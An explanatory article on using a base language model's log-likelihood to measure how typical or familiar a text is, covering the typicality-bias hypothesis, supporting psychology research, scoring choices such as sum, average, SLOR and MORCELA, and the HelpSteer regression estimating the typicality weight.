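# Base-model log-likelihood as a measure of how typical or familiar a text feels

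## What the log-likelihood measures and why it stands in for familiarity

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, before any training on instructions or people's preferences. Because it gives a probability to any string of words, researchers can use it to measure how ordinary a piece of writing is. Text that resembles the training collection gets a higher probability than odd text.

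Researchers who suspect that people favour familiar-sounding text often use a base model's log-likelihood to measure how familiar a text sounds. The best-known example is *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people who rate chatbot responses tend to prefer the ones a base model makes likely, and that this preference helps explain why trained models repeat themselves. The log-likelihood is simple to calculate, but some of the reasons for treating it as a measure of familiarity are weaker than they look.

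### A sentence scored token by token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the preceding tokens. To score a text, a researcher runs it through the model and records the probability assigned to each token that actually appears.

Suppose the prompt is "How was the film?" and the response is "It was a bit long." The probabilities here are invented.

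| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| was | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| a | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| bit | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| long | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.00018. For a response of several hundred tokens the product would be extremely small, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the response given the prompt, here −8.62. Dividing by the six tokens gives the per-token log-likelihood, −1.44. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, and it is lower for more predictable text. Here it is about 4.2, roughly the perplexity of choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step.

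If "damp" replaces "long" with a probability of 0.0004 and everything else stays the same, the log-likelihood drops to −13.92 and the per-token figure to −2.32. The perplexity rises to about 10, more than double what it was, because of one unexpected word. "A bit damp" might be a good remark about a film set in a Welsh winter, but the score reflects only how unlikely the word was in that place.

### Preference data, rewards and mode collapse

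To turn a base model into an assistant, developers collect preference data: they show people two or more responses to the same prompt and record which one they judged better. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to this data. The reward model gives each response a number, called its reward, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

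The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to choices. It makes the chance that response A beats response B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the chances.

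Zhang and colleagues split the reward of a response into three parts:

reward = quality + α × log-likelihood + noise

Quality here means how well the response does its job, and the log-likelihood is the one the base model gives it. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two responses to the same prompt. The coefficient α is the typicality weight, which is zero if raters don't care how probable a response is once its quality is fixed. The hypothesis of typicality bias is that α is positive, so raters favour the more probable of two equally good responses. If the two film remarks are equally good, their difference of 0.88 nats per token and an invented α of 0.5 give a reward gap of 0.44, and a rater would pick "long" over "damp" about 61% of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from a set of rated responses called HelpSteer and got 0.57 and 0.65 with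 two different base models.

Mode collapse is a trained model's tendency to give a few stereotyped responses where many would do. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a model that tells the same joke in response to five requests for a coffee joke. Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, borrowed the term from work on an older family of generative models and compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a later version, text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the later version strongly preferred 97. Janus first attributed this to RLHF, but corrected the post after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. The term therefore describes the narrow range of responses, whatever its cause. One proposed cause is typicality bias. If raters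 reward the most ordinary response, training on their choices should push a model towards it.

### Four meanings of "typical"

Zhang and colleagues use several words for the text that people supposedly favour, including "familiar", "conventional", "predictable" and "typical". These are close enough in meaning for everyday speech, but they have to be kept separate for a measurement, because "typical" can mean at least four different things.

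A rare wording can still be predictable, because predictability depends on what comes before it. "Ouagadougou" is a rare word in English, but it is close to certain after "The capital of Burkina Faso is".

Psychologists usually use "typicality" to mean how good an example of its kind people judge something to be. Most people would call a robin a better example of a bird than a chicken, even though English writers mention chickens far more often. Likewise, a poem can be a perfect example of a sonnet even if nobody could have guessed its lines.

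How familiar a text feels depends on who is reading. A base model can predict the standard clauses of a lease almost word for word, but they are strange to someone who has never rented a home. A family's catchphrase is familiar to the family even though the model gives it a low likelihood.

The log-likelihood measures predictability in context. Frequency comes into it, since a model with little context to go on has to fall back on common words. It has no such direct tie to goodness of example or to felt familiarity. Zhang and colleagues write that a base model's "probability scores inherently capture text typicality". If typicality means predictability, that is true by definition. If it means either of the things that depend on people, it is an empirical claim and needs evidence. (Information theory has a technical sense as well, the typical set, to which a highly probable text need not belong.)

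### The argument for the proxy

Written out in full, the case for using the log-likelihood as a measure of familiarity runs like this:

1. People like what they have met before and what is easy to take in.
2. What people have met resembles what people write down.
3. Developers fit a base model to what people write down.
4. So a base model's probability for a text should track how familiar the text feels, and through that how much people like it.

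Zhang and colleagues cite work on mere exposure, processing fluency, availability and schema congruity to support the claim about liking. Much of this work did not use paragraphs of prose, and some of it did not study liking.

The mere-exposure effect is an increase in liking caused by repeated exposure alone. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) gave 72 people invented seven-letter words, told them the words were Turkish, and varied how often each person saw and pronounced each word, from never to 25 times. He then asked them to guess whether each word meant something good or bad. All twelve words got better ratings from the people who had encountered them more often. In a second experiment, people only looked at Chinese-like characters for about two seconds at a time, and the effect appeared for all but one character.

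Zajonc also had evidence from real words. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the word more students chose was also the more frequent one in a standard count of printed English. People may simply write more about things they like, which weakens this evidence. Zajonc raised the problem himself, noting that people might like roses because there are many of them, or growers might plant many because people like them. The same ambiguity applies to a base model trained on ordinary writing. Cheerful text may get a higher probability because cheerful words are common, and raters may like it because it is cheerful.

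Amster and Glasman repeated the exposure procedure with well-known English words and found no effect. Zajonc replied that liking rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so seeing a word ten more times should change almost nothing for someone who has already seen it a thousand times. This mildly supports log-likelihood as a proxy, since it is also on a logarithmic scale. But it means that the clean experimental evidence comes from material people had hardly ever seen, whereas a rater reading a chatbot's answer knows nearly every word in it. Anything new to the rater is in the phrasing and the ideas, which these experiments did not vary.

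Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, links predictable text to liking more directly. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) proposes that the more fluently people process an object, the more they enjoy it. The evidence comes largely from pictures and other simple stimuli. In one experiment, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline flashed too briefly to notice. When the outline matched, they recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In another, people liked a picture more when it followed a matching word, such as "dog" before a picture of a dog, than when it followed an unrelated word.

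However, the effect disappeared when experimenters told people that background music might be affecting their feelings about the pictures. According to Reber and colleagues, it is strongest when the ease is unexpected and its source is unknown. Their theory covers only pleasure that arises without reasoning, not judgements of artistic value, which often take a good deal of thought. A rater who works through guidelines to decide which of two answers is more helpful seems closer to making that kind of deliberate judgement. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) also describes a separate body of research that links liking to features that are hard to process.

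*From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) studies actual prose. It compares lay summaries of papers from the journal PNAS written by the language model GPT-4 with those written by the scientists. GPT-4's summaries used more common words and were easier to read. In an experiment with 274 people, readers rated the writers of the simpler summaries as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. When Markowitz repeated the comparison with 250 new people and 20 pairs of summaries instead of five, readers still rated these writers as less intelligent, but the gain in credibility was only marginal and the gain in trustworthiness was no longer statistically significant. So simpler wording does not improve every judgement, and the improvements may depend on the texts. Readers also understood the simpler summaries better. A rater who prefers an answer because it is clearer is responding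 to its quality, which is not a bias.

Availability fits the argument less well. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) found that people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The study doesn't address liking. If anything, it counts against the proxy, because it shows that people's sense of how common something is can differ from how common it is in print, which is what a base model learns from.

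Research on schema congruity, the fit between a thing and what people expect of its category, points partly in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues cite it for the idea that people accept information less critically when it matches their expectations. *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989), the consumer research they cite, found in three experiments with new products that people rated products highest when they departed moderately from the category, and lower when they fitted it perfectly or clashed with it badly. *How Does Incongruity Perception Influence Product Evaluation?*, a later conference paper, describes the predicted relation as an inverted U, in which evaluation first rises with incongruity and then falls. *The Moderating Role of Prior Knowledge in Schema-Based Product Evaluation* (Peracchio and Tybout, 1996) found the advantage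 of moderate incongruity only among people who knew little about the category. The level of congruity did not affect knowledgeable consumers' evaluations.

If anything like this holds for text, raters would like a slightly surprising answer best. The reward equation can't represent this preference, since with a positive α, higher probability always means higher reward. A straight line fitted to a curve with that peak could have a positive, negative or near-zero slope, depending on which part of the curve the responses cover.

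The psychology research makes a preference for familiar text plausible, but the size and shape of that preference are unknown. The first step relies on the assumption that effects found with invented words, pictures and products also occur when someone compares two paragraphs for helpfulness.

The next step assumes that written text is a fair sample of what a reader has met. To check whether counts of printed words reflect people's own habits, Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, the report that preceded his monograph, cites a study in which students at Harvard and Antioch College estimated how probable various words were. Their estimates correlated at around 0.80 with the printed count. This is a close match, but only for isolated words and students at two American colleges in the 1950s. A modern training collection also contains much that few people ever read, such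 as product listings and computer code, and lacks most of what people hear in conversation.

Developers fit base models to written text. Treating a model's log-likelihood as a measure of familiarity also assumes that the model fits the kind of text under study well, and that the developers' choice of sources has not skewed the fit. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, if the training data contains many copies of the same page, the model will give that page's wording a very high probability, even if few people have seen it.

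Using log-likelihood as a measure of familiarity also assumes that text feels more familiar when it is more predictable in context. Readers slow down at words with high surprisal, which is good evidence that log-likelihood is related to reading effort. It doesn't establish that predictable text feels like something they have met before.

### Familiar to a model, familiar to a person

In research on language models, "familiarity" can also mean the model's own exposure to a text. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) define epistemic familiarity in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* as the likelihood that a model encountered related claims or entities during training. Since they could not inspect the training data, they used statements that were likely to differ in familiarity. Some were true ("The city of Surat is located in India") and some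 were false. Others came from fiction that is probably well represented online, like the claim that Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob SquarePants's home, is in the Pacific Ocean. Synthetic statements used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

They then used token probability to check that the sorting had worked. For Llama 3 8B, the tokens naming the object of a city statement, such as "India", had a mean probability of 0.229 in true statements, 0.220 in false ones, 0.160 in fictional ones and 0.023 in synthetic ones. One would expect the large drop for invented places if the probability tracks the model's exposure. True and false statements had nearly the same mean, so a claim can look familiar by this measure and still be wrong.

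The difference affected how the models behaved. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements of one type before a question about whether another statement was true. With synthetic statements about cities in the prompt, the median model of the 21 tested stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had previously accepted. With fictional statements, the median was 27%.

All of this concerns the model's exposure. Dies and colleagues did not ask people how familiar the statements felt, and their results do not depend on it. People could easily order the statements differently. Many readers know Bikini Bottom well but could not place Surat, a real city of several million people. The model and the reader will agree about invented names, because those are strange to everybody. Most pairs of chatbot responses contain nothing so odd. Both responses are fluent and on topic, and either one can be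 more or less familiar to a particular rater than to the model. A pharmacist and a film critic who rate the same two answers have different backgrounds, but the base model's score for each answer is the same for both raters.

Researchers use the score anyway because it is practical. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer. Getting five people to rate each response for familiarity could take nearly 69,000 judgements, all from new raters, since the original ones have moved on. Running the same text through a base model costs little and requires no raters. The score is continuous, so it can separate two responses that would tie on a five-point scale. Researchers can compute it for any text, including preference data collected years ago for another purpose, and others can check it using the same model and text.

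## Scoring a response: prompt, length and choice of model

The log-likelihood of a response depends on the scoring model, the text that precedes the response, and how the researcher combines the token probabilities. To compute it, the researcher chooses a base model, puts the prompt in front of the response, picks out the probabilities of the response's own tokens, and adds or averages their logarithms.

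### Choosing the base model

The scoring model should be a base model, because later training changes the probabilities. A model trained on raters' choices gives higher probabilities to the kinds of response that raters liked. Using it to test whether raters like probable text would partly measure the effect of that training.

The choice of scoring model can have a large effect. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) scored very short stories with the base model and the fully trained assistant from OLMo-2, an open family of language models. For stories written by the base model, log-likelihood per token was 0.43 nats lower under the assistant than under the base model. For stories written by a version trained on preference data, it was 0.57 nats higher. Changing the scoring model therefore shifted the gap between the two groups by 1 nat per token.

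Another cause of that shift is that the base model had written the first group of stories, and a model gives high probabilities to text it generated itself. The scoring model should therefore be one that wrote none of the responses. For another comparison, Nik Khah and Bahreini scored OLMo-2's stories with the base model of an unrelated family, Mistral.

Later training matters less for grammar. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) used pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", and counted how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher log-likelihood. The base version of Llama 3 did so for 79.6% of the English pairs and the instruction-trained version for 77.1%. Mixtral's two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

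Models from different developers also give the same text different scores, and can even rank texts differently. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports perplexities for human writing under three open models that handle both text and images. A sample of web text had a perplexity of 9.4 under InternVL3, 14.2 under Qwen3-VL and 37.0 under Llama 4 Scout. Under InternVL3, the web text was more predictable than a set of stories people had written about film clips, but under the other two models it was less predictable. These models can follow instructions, so they are not pure base models, but base models differ in their training data too. A result is more reliable if it holds with two base models from different developers, as Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α did.

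### Putting the prompt in front

The model should be given the prompt along with the response, because raters judge the response as a reply to that prompt. "It was a bit long" is a likely reply to "How was the film?" but an odd one to "What is the capital of Peru?"

Leaving out the prompt also distorts comparisons between short and long responses. Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored each story alone, a mistake they later corrected, so the model had no information about the topic when it reached the opening tokens. One OLMo-2 story, which consisted of the single word "Silence", had a negative log-likelihood of 6.2 nats per token, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 500. With the prompt in front, stories by OLMo-2's base model averaged 1.9 nats per token under Mistral's base model.

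The error is largest for short responses because the extra negative log-likelihood from starting without a prompt is averaged over fewer tokens, which makes these responses look unusual merely because they are short. If starting without a prompt adds 6 nats in total, the average rises by 1 nat per token for a six-token response but by only 0.03 for a 200-token response.

When a text has no prompt, its first token has no preceding text to be predicted from. Many models have a special beginning-of-text marker that can come before it, but others were trained without one. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) used the marker with the OPT family of models, but with the Pythia family they left the first token out of both the score and the length.

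The exact wording around the prompt also matters. A base model continues documents and has no built-in user and assistant roles, so the researcher has to write a frame that makes the response a natural continuation. Nik Khah and Bahreini used "Writing prompt:", then the prompt, a blank line and "Response:". The models had been given the same frame when they wrote the stories.

Small additions to the frame can change which text scores higher. When Ide and colleagues put "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." before each sentence, the accuracy of Llama 3's base version rose from 79.6% to 84.4%. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) reports that putting related grammatical sentences in front raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, while ungrammatical ones lowered it sharply and unrelated sentences from Wikipedia had no significant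 effect. Worked examples or earlier turns of a conversation could therefore shift a response's score. If the rater saw an earlier conversation, it belongs in front of the response. Otherwise the frame should be short and the same for every response.

### Counting only the response's tokens

The score should include only the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, computed with the prompt as context. If the score is a sum, including the prompt's own log-probabilities doesn't change the comparison between two responses to the same prompt, because it adds the same amount to both. Including them in an average can distort the comparison, because the prompt makes up a larger share of the tokens when the response is short.

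*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) applies the rule within single sentences. It scores a grammatical construction by taking its probability given the preceding words and dividing by the length of the construction alone.

Scoring a response also requires deciding whether to include the end-of-text marker, which most models can predict. The sum gives the probability that a text starts with these words if the marker is left out, and that it consists of exactly these words if the marker is included. Including the marker can greatly lower the score of a response that a length limit cut off mid-sentence, as happened to some of Nik Khah and Bahreini's stories. Either choice is defensible if it is the same for every response.

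### Sum or average

The earlier reply to "How was the film?" was "It was a bit long." A longer reply is "It was a bit long, but I enjoyed it." Both begin with the same five tokens, which have a total log-likelihood of −7.93 nats. The longer reply continues as follows, again with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| , | 0.30 | 1.20 |
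| but | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| I | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| enjoyed | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| it | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The short reply has a log-likelihood of −8.62 over 6 tokens, and the long one has −12.48 over 11. The short reply is more typical by total log-likelihood, but the long one is more typical by the average per token (−1.13 against −1.44).

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The sum measures how probable the whole response is. Each extra token lowers it or leaves it unchanged, because no probability is above 1. The average measures how predictable the text is per token, so it rises when the added tokens are, on average, easier to predict than the earlier ones.

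The choice between summed and average log-likelihood matters for preference data because raters may like long answers for their content. With the sum, this preference looks like a dislike of probable text, while averaging can make it look like a liking for probable text, since longer texts tend to have higher averages. The choice also affects the argument that typicality bias leads to mode collapse, because that argument is about the probabilities of whole responses.

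Averages are also harder to compare between models, because models divide text into tokens differently. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) gives the example of "beehive", which may be one token for one model and "bee" plus "hive" for another. If both models give the word the same probability, it adds the same amount to both sums, but the second model's sum is divided by more tokens. Dividing by the number of words or characters avoids the problem, since those counts do not depend on the model. In the paper's experiments, dividing by the number of tokens made little difference to how the models compared, but all the sentences were eight words long, so there was little variation in length to correct for.

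### Short texts, repetition and punctuation

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how perplexity behaves on good text. They used the large version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, to score 2,786 passages of 3 to 481 tokens from well-regarded Wikipedia articles.

Short passages scored worse. Most of those under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly steady only above about 100 tokens. For example, the sentence "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity." had a perplexity of 188 on its own. The sentence before it in the article, about Nero's rulings, had a perplexity of 77, and the two together had 61. Working back from these figures gives the second sentence a perplexity of about 40 when it follows the first, because the model then has context for it. Nik Khah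 and Bahreini found the same cold-start problem four years later with newer models. Putting the prompt before the response should remove much of it.

Repeating the end of a passage improved its score. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 36. With twelve repetitions it fell to 5. A few passages with enormous perplexities inflate the 412 figure, but a single repetition raised the perplexity of only 2.4% of the passages. The model can predict the copy from the original, so the copied tokens get high probabilities and improve the average log-likelihood per token, though they cannot improve the total.

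Removing only the final punctuation mark also raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, although a few extreme passages may account for much of the rise. In the example above, the full stop in "It was a bit long." is easier to predict than most of the words, so removing it lowers the average log-likelihood from −1.44 to −1.59 but raises the sum from −8.62 to −7.93. A final full stop could therefore decide which of two short, similar responses counts as more typical.

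Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the finding about repetition in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, which compares ways of making models write about a chosen subject. They measured perplexity with an outside base model and rated fluency with a larger language model, whose ratings they checked against their own. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. Some looping text ("If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot") had low perplexity, and some fluent text had high perplexity because it was original ("like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer"). The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

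Many of these methods damaged the text in ways seldom seen in ordinary chatbot responses, so the zero correlation may not carry over to preference data. Loops are still a problem there when they occur, because a looping response would get an excellent per-token score for typicality even though no reader would call it typical. Researchers can use the type-token ratio to find such responses before scoring, although the ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer. Neither Macocco and colleagues nor Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the effect of punctuation.

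### Correcting for length and word frequency

Linguists have used log-likelihoods for years to predict acceptability, meaning how natural or well formed a sentence sounds to native speakers. Long sentences and rare words lower a log-likelihood much more than they lower people's ratings, so linguists have devised several corrections. In the formulas below, p is the log-likelihood of a sentence and n is the number of tokens in it.

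MeanLP is another name for the per-token log-likelihood:

MeanLP = p / n

PenLP divides by a number that grows more slowly than the length:

PenLP = p / ((5 + n) / (5 + 1))^0.8

The exponent 0.8 is a convention. It is often written α, but it is unrelated to the typicality weight. According to Lappin, the formula was already widely used in machine translation to compare candidate translations of different lengths.

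SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, also corrects for word frequency. Let u be the sum of the logarithms of the tokens' overall frequencies, ignoring context:

SLOR = (p − u) / n

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) shows that SLOR measures how much, on average, the context raises a token's probability above its usual frequency.

SLOR gives frequency exactly the same weight as the log-likelihood, and it assumes that dividing by n deals with length. Tjuatja and colleagues replaced these assumptions with two numbers estimated from people's ratings, in a score they call MORCELA:

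MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / n

Here β sets the size of the frequency correction and γ adjusts the correction for length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated β and γ by fitting a linear regression of people's ratings on p/n, u/n and 1/n. If the coefficients are a, b and c, respectively, then β = −b/a and γ = c/a.

The next table applies the formulas to the two film replies. It uses invented values for u (−34 for the short reply and −63 for the long one), β (0.6) and γ (5). Higher scores are better in every row.

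| Score | "It was a bit long." | "It was a bit long, but I enjoyed it." |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −8.62 | −12.48 |
| MeanLP | −1.44 | −1.13 |
| PenLP | −5.31 | −5.69 |
| SLOR | 4.23 | 4.59 |
| MORCELA | 2.80 | 2.76 |

MeanLP and SLOR rank the long reply higher, and the other scores rank the short one higher. With a slightly smaller γ, MORCELA would also rank the long reply higher.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested their score on 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal that Americans had rated for acceptability. For every model they tried, it correlated better with the ratings than SLOR did, by up to 0.17. It also correlated better than the plain sum, by up to 0.33. Ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.86, which is a rough ceiling for any score. The estimated β was always below 1 and γ was always positive, so SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. Larger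 models needed less correction for frequency because they are better at predicting rare words from context.

No single correction has worked best in every comparison. Lappin reports that SLOR worked best for recurrent networks, an older kind of model, where the correlation with people's ratings reached 0.53. For two later models, BERT and XLNet, PenLP worked best, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.74. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did poorly with its models, and adds versions that correct for word frequency without dividing by length.

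SLOR and MORCELA also need word frequencies from the model's training data, which developers often keep private. Ide and colleagues left SLOR out for this reason. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) takes the frequencies from Wikipedia instead. Hu and colleagues counted tokens in a million items from a public web collection. For OPT, Tjuatja and colleagues estimated the frequencies from 100,000 texts generated by the largest OPT model they tested. These substitutes will differ most for rare words, where the correction is largest.

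Correcting for word frequency may be a mistake in a study of familiarity. The correction helps predict acceptability because people do not find a sentence less grammatical when it contains a rare word. They may well find it less familiar, though, and in Zajonc's experiments frequency itself increased liking. SLOR is also highest for rare words in their expected places. After "The capital of Burkina Faso is", the word "Ouagadougou" adds far more to the score than an equally predictable "the" would add elsewhere. An answer full of correctly used pharmacological terms could therefore have a high SLOR and still be strange to most readers. For familiarity, the plain sum and the average are easier to interpret, with response length as a separate variable in the analysis.

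### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Grammar is a useful test for these scores because we usually know whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences from five collections and scored them with GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, using the sum, MeanLP, SLOR and two other corrections. For each score they calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The area was never above 0.75, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

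The same models did better on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, like the two about casseroles. The grammatical sentence in each pair had the higher log-likelihood about 80% of the time.

Hu and colleagues explain the difference by separating what a sentence says, its message, from whether it says it grammatically. If ε is the small chance that a writer makes an error, then approximately:

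log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) = log P(message) + log ε + constant

Both sentences in a minimal pair have the same message, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels the message's probability, and the difference reflects the error. In a mixed pool the messages differ, and the differences in their probabilities can easily be larger than the drop caused by an error. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

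The account also predicts that the two log-likelihoods in a pair should be correlated, and less strongly the more the meanings differ. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in both English and Chinese. Within closely matched pairs, the difference in log-likelihood also correlated with the difference in people's ratings.

The best way to handle length also depends on the comparison. On Ide and colleagues' minimal pairs, the plain sum was more accurate than either length correction. With the Llama 3 base model on Chinese pairs, accuracy was 83.2% for the sum, 80.3% for PenLP and 74.5% for MeanLP. In Hu and colleagues' mixed pool, MeanLP and SLOR did best. A likely reason is that the sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same length, so correcting for length helps little and can introduce errors. In a mixed pool, much of the variation in the sum comes from length.

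Preference data resembles the mixed pool more than the minimal pairs, because two responses to the same prompt usually say different things. If one answer recommends Paris for a honeymoon and the other recommends Tbilisi, the difference in log-likelihood reflects the popularity of the two cities as well as the wording. A researcher who wants to know whether raters favour familiar phrasing needs pairs of responses with the same content.

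### What a study should report

Another researcher can reproduce a score only if the study gives:

- the exact version of the base model and its numerical precision (Ide and colleagues compressed theirs to four bits per parameter)
- whether that model, or a close relative, wrote any of the responses
- the full text in front of each response, including line breaks and any start marker
- which tokens count towards the score, and whether an end marker is among them
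- the formula, with the values of any constants and the source of any word frequencies
- the rules for empty, unfinished and repetitive responses, and any changes to punctuation or spacing
- the lengths of the responses, and the main result with both the sum and the average

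## Testing whether annotators favour likely text

Zhang and colleagues tested for typicality bias in two ways. They estimated the typicality weight, α, from pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct, and they counted how often the preferred response in a pair was the more probable one. The estimate of α is the stronger evidence because they made some attempt to hold quality fixed when estimating it.

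In symbols, the reward equation is:

r = r_true + α × log π_ref + ε

Here r_true is the quality of response y to prompt x, π_ref is the base model's probability for y given x, and ε is the noise, which depends only on x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the noise cancels, which leaves:

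log-odds that A beats B = r_true(A) − r_true(B) + α × [log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B)]

The log-probabilities are easy to compute, but nobody can observe r_true. But if A and B are equally good, the two r_true terms also cancel, and any remaining preference for the more probable response shows up in α. So the test needs pairs of equally good responses, or at least a measure of quality to include in the regression. Zhang and colleagues used correctness ratings for both purposes.

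### Building the pairs from HelpSteer

The ratings come from HelpSteer, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 10,459 prompts and generated four responses to each with an in-house model of 43 billion parameters. About 200 people in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 scored responses remained.

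The correctness rating measures whether a response includes all the pertinent facts and makes no errors. It is a sensible proxy for quality in this dataset because its correlation with helpfulness is 0.85, so it alone accounts for about 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that the four ratings other than helpfulness together also account for 73%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing once correctness is known.

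The raters scored each response separately. Zhang and colleagues then paired responses to the same prompt and treated the one with the higher helpfulness score as the winner. The regression ignores the size of the difference, so a 4 against a 3 counts the same as a 4 against a 0.

The successor dataset, HelpSteer2, suggests that winners inferred in this way mostly match people's direct choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.90 between annotators' direct preferences and the difference in separately collected helpfulness scores. Separate scoring also avoids the effect of presentation order, which shifted the direct preferences by about 5%. However, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were tied. A five-point scale is evidently too coarse for a tie to show that two responses are equally good, and the same presumably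 applies to correctness scores.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs in which both responses had the same correctness score. A second version used all 28,283 pairs. Four responses to a prompt make six pairs, so HelpSteer should yield about 55,000. Zhang and colleagues most likely dropped pairs with tied helpfulness scores, since those have no winner. If so, the 6,874 pairs are a selected group that raters scored the same on correctness but differently on helpfulness.

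Many HelpSteer prompts include a passage to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about, and the average prompt is about five times as long as the average response. Brainstorming and free generation each make up only about 10% of prompts. The estimate of α therefore comes mostly from routine tasks, although the problem that typicality bias is supposed to explain is most obvious in jokes and stories.

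### Fitting the regression

Zhang and colleagues computed the per-token log-likelihood of each response under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base from Meta and GLM 4.5 Base from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Neither had written the responses. For each pair they subtracted one average from the other to get a gap in nats per token. (The reward equation contains the total log-likelihood, so the α they estimated is not quite the α in the equation.)

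With quality assumed equal, the model becomes:

P(A is rated more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × gap))

Logistic regression finds the value of α that makes the observed winners most probable. It doesn't matter which response a researcher calls A, because swapping the labels reverses both the sign of the gap and the result. For the 28,283 pairs, Zhang and colleagues added the difference in correctness scores as a second variable, with its own coefficient.

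| Base model | Pairs | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.569 | 0.073 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.649 | 0.072 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, correctness as a variable | 0.456 | 0.048 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, correctness as a variable | 0.489 | 0.048 | 1.83 |

One response can appear in up to three pairs, so an unusually good or bad response affects several results at once. The standard errors are cluster-robust to allow for this. On the equally correct pairs, the 95% confidence interval for α is about 0.43 to 0.71 with Llama and 0.51 to 0.79 with GLM. If the true α were zero, estimates this large would occur less than once in 10^14 tries.

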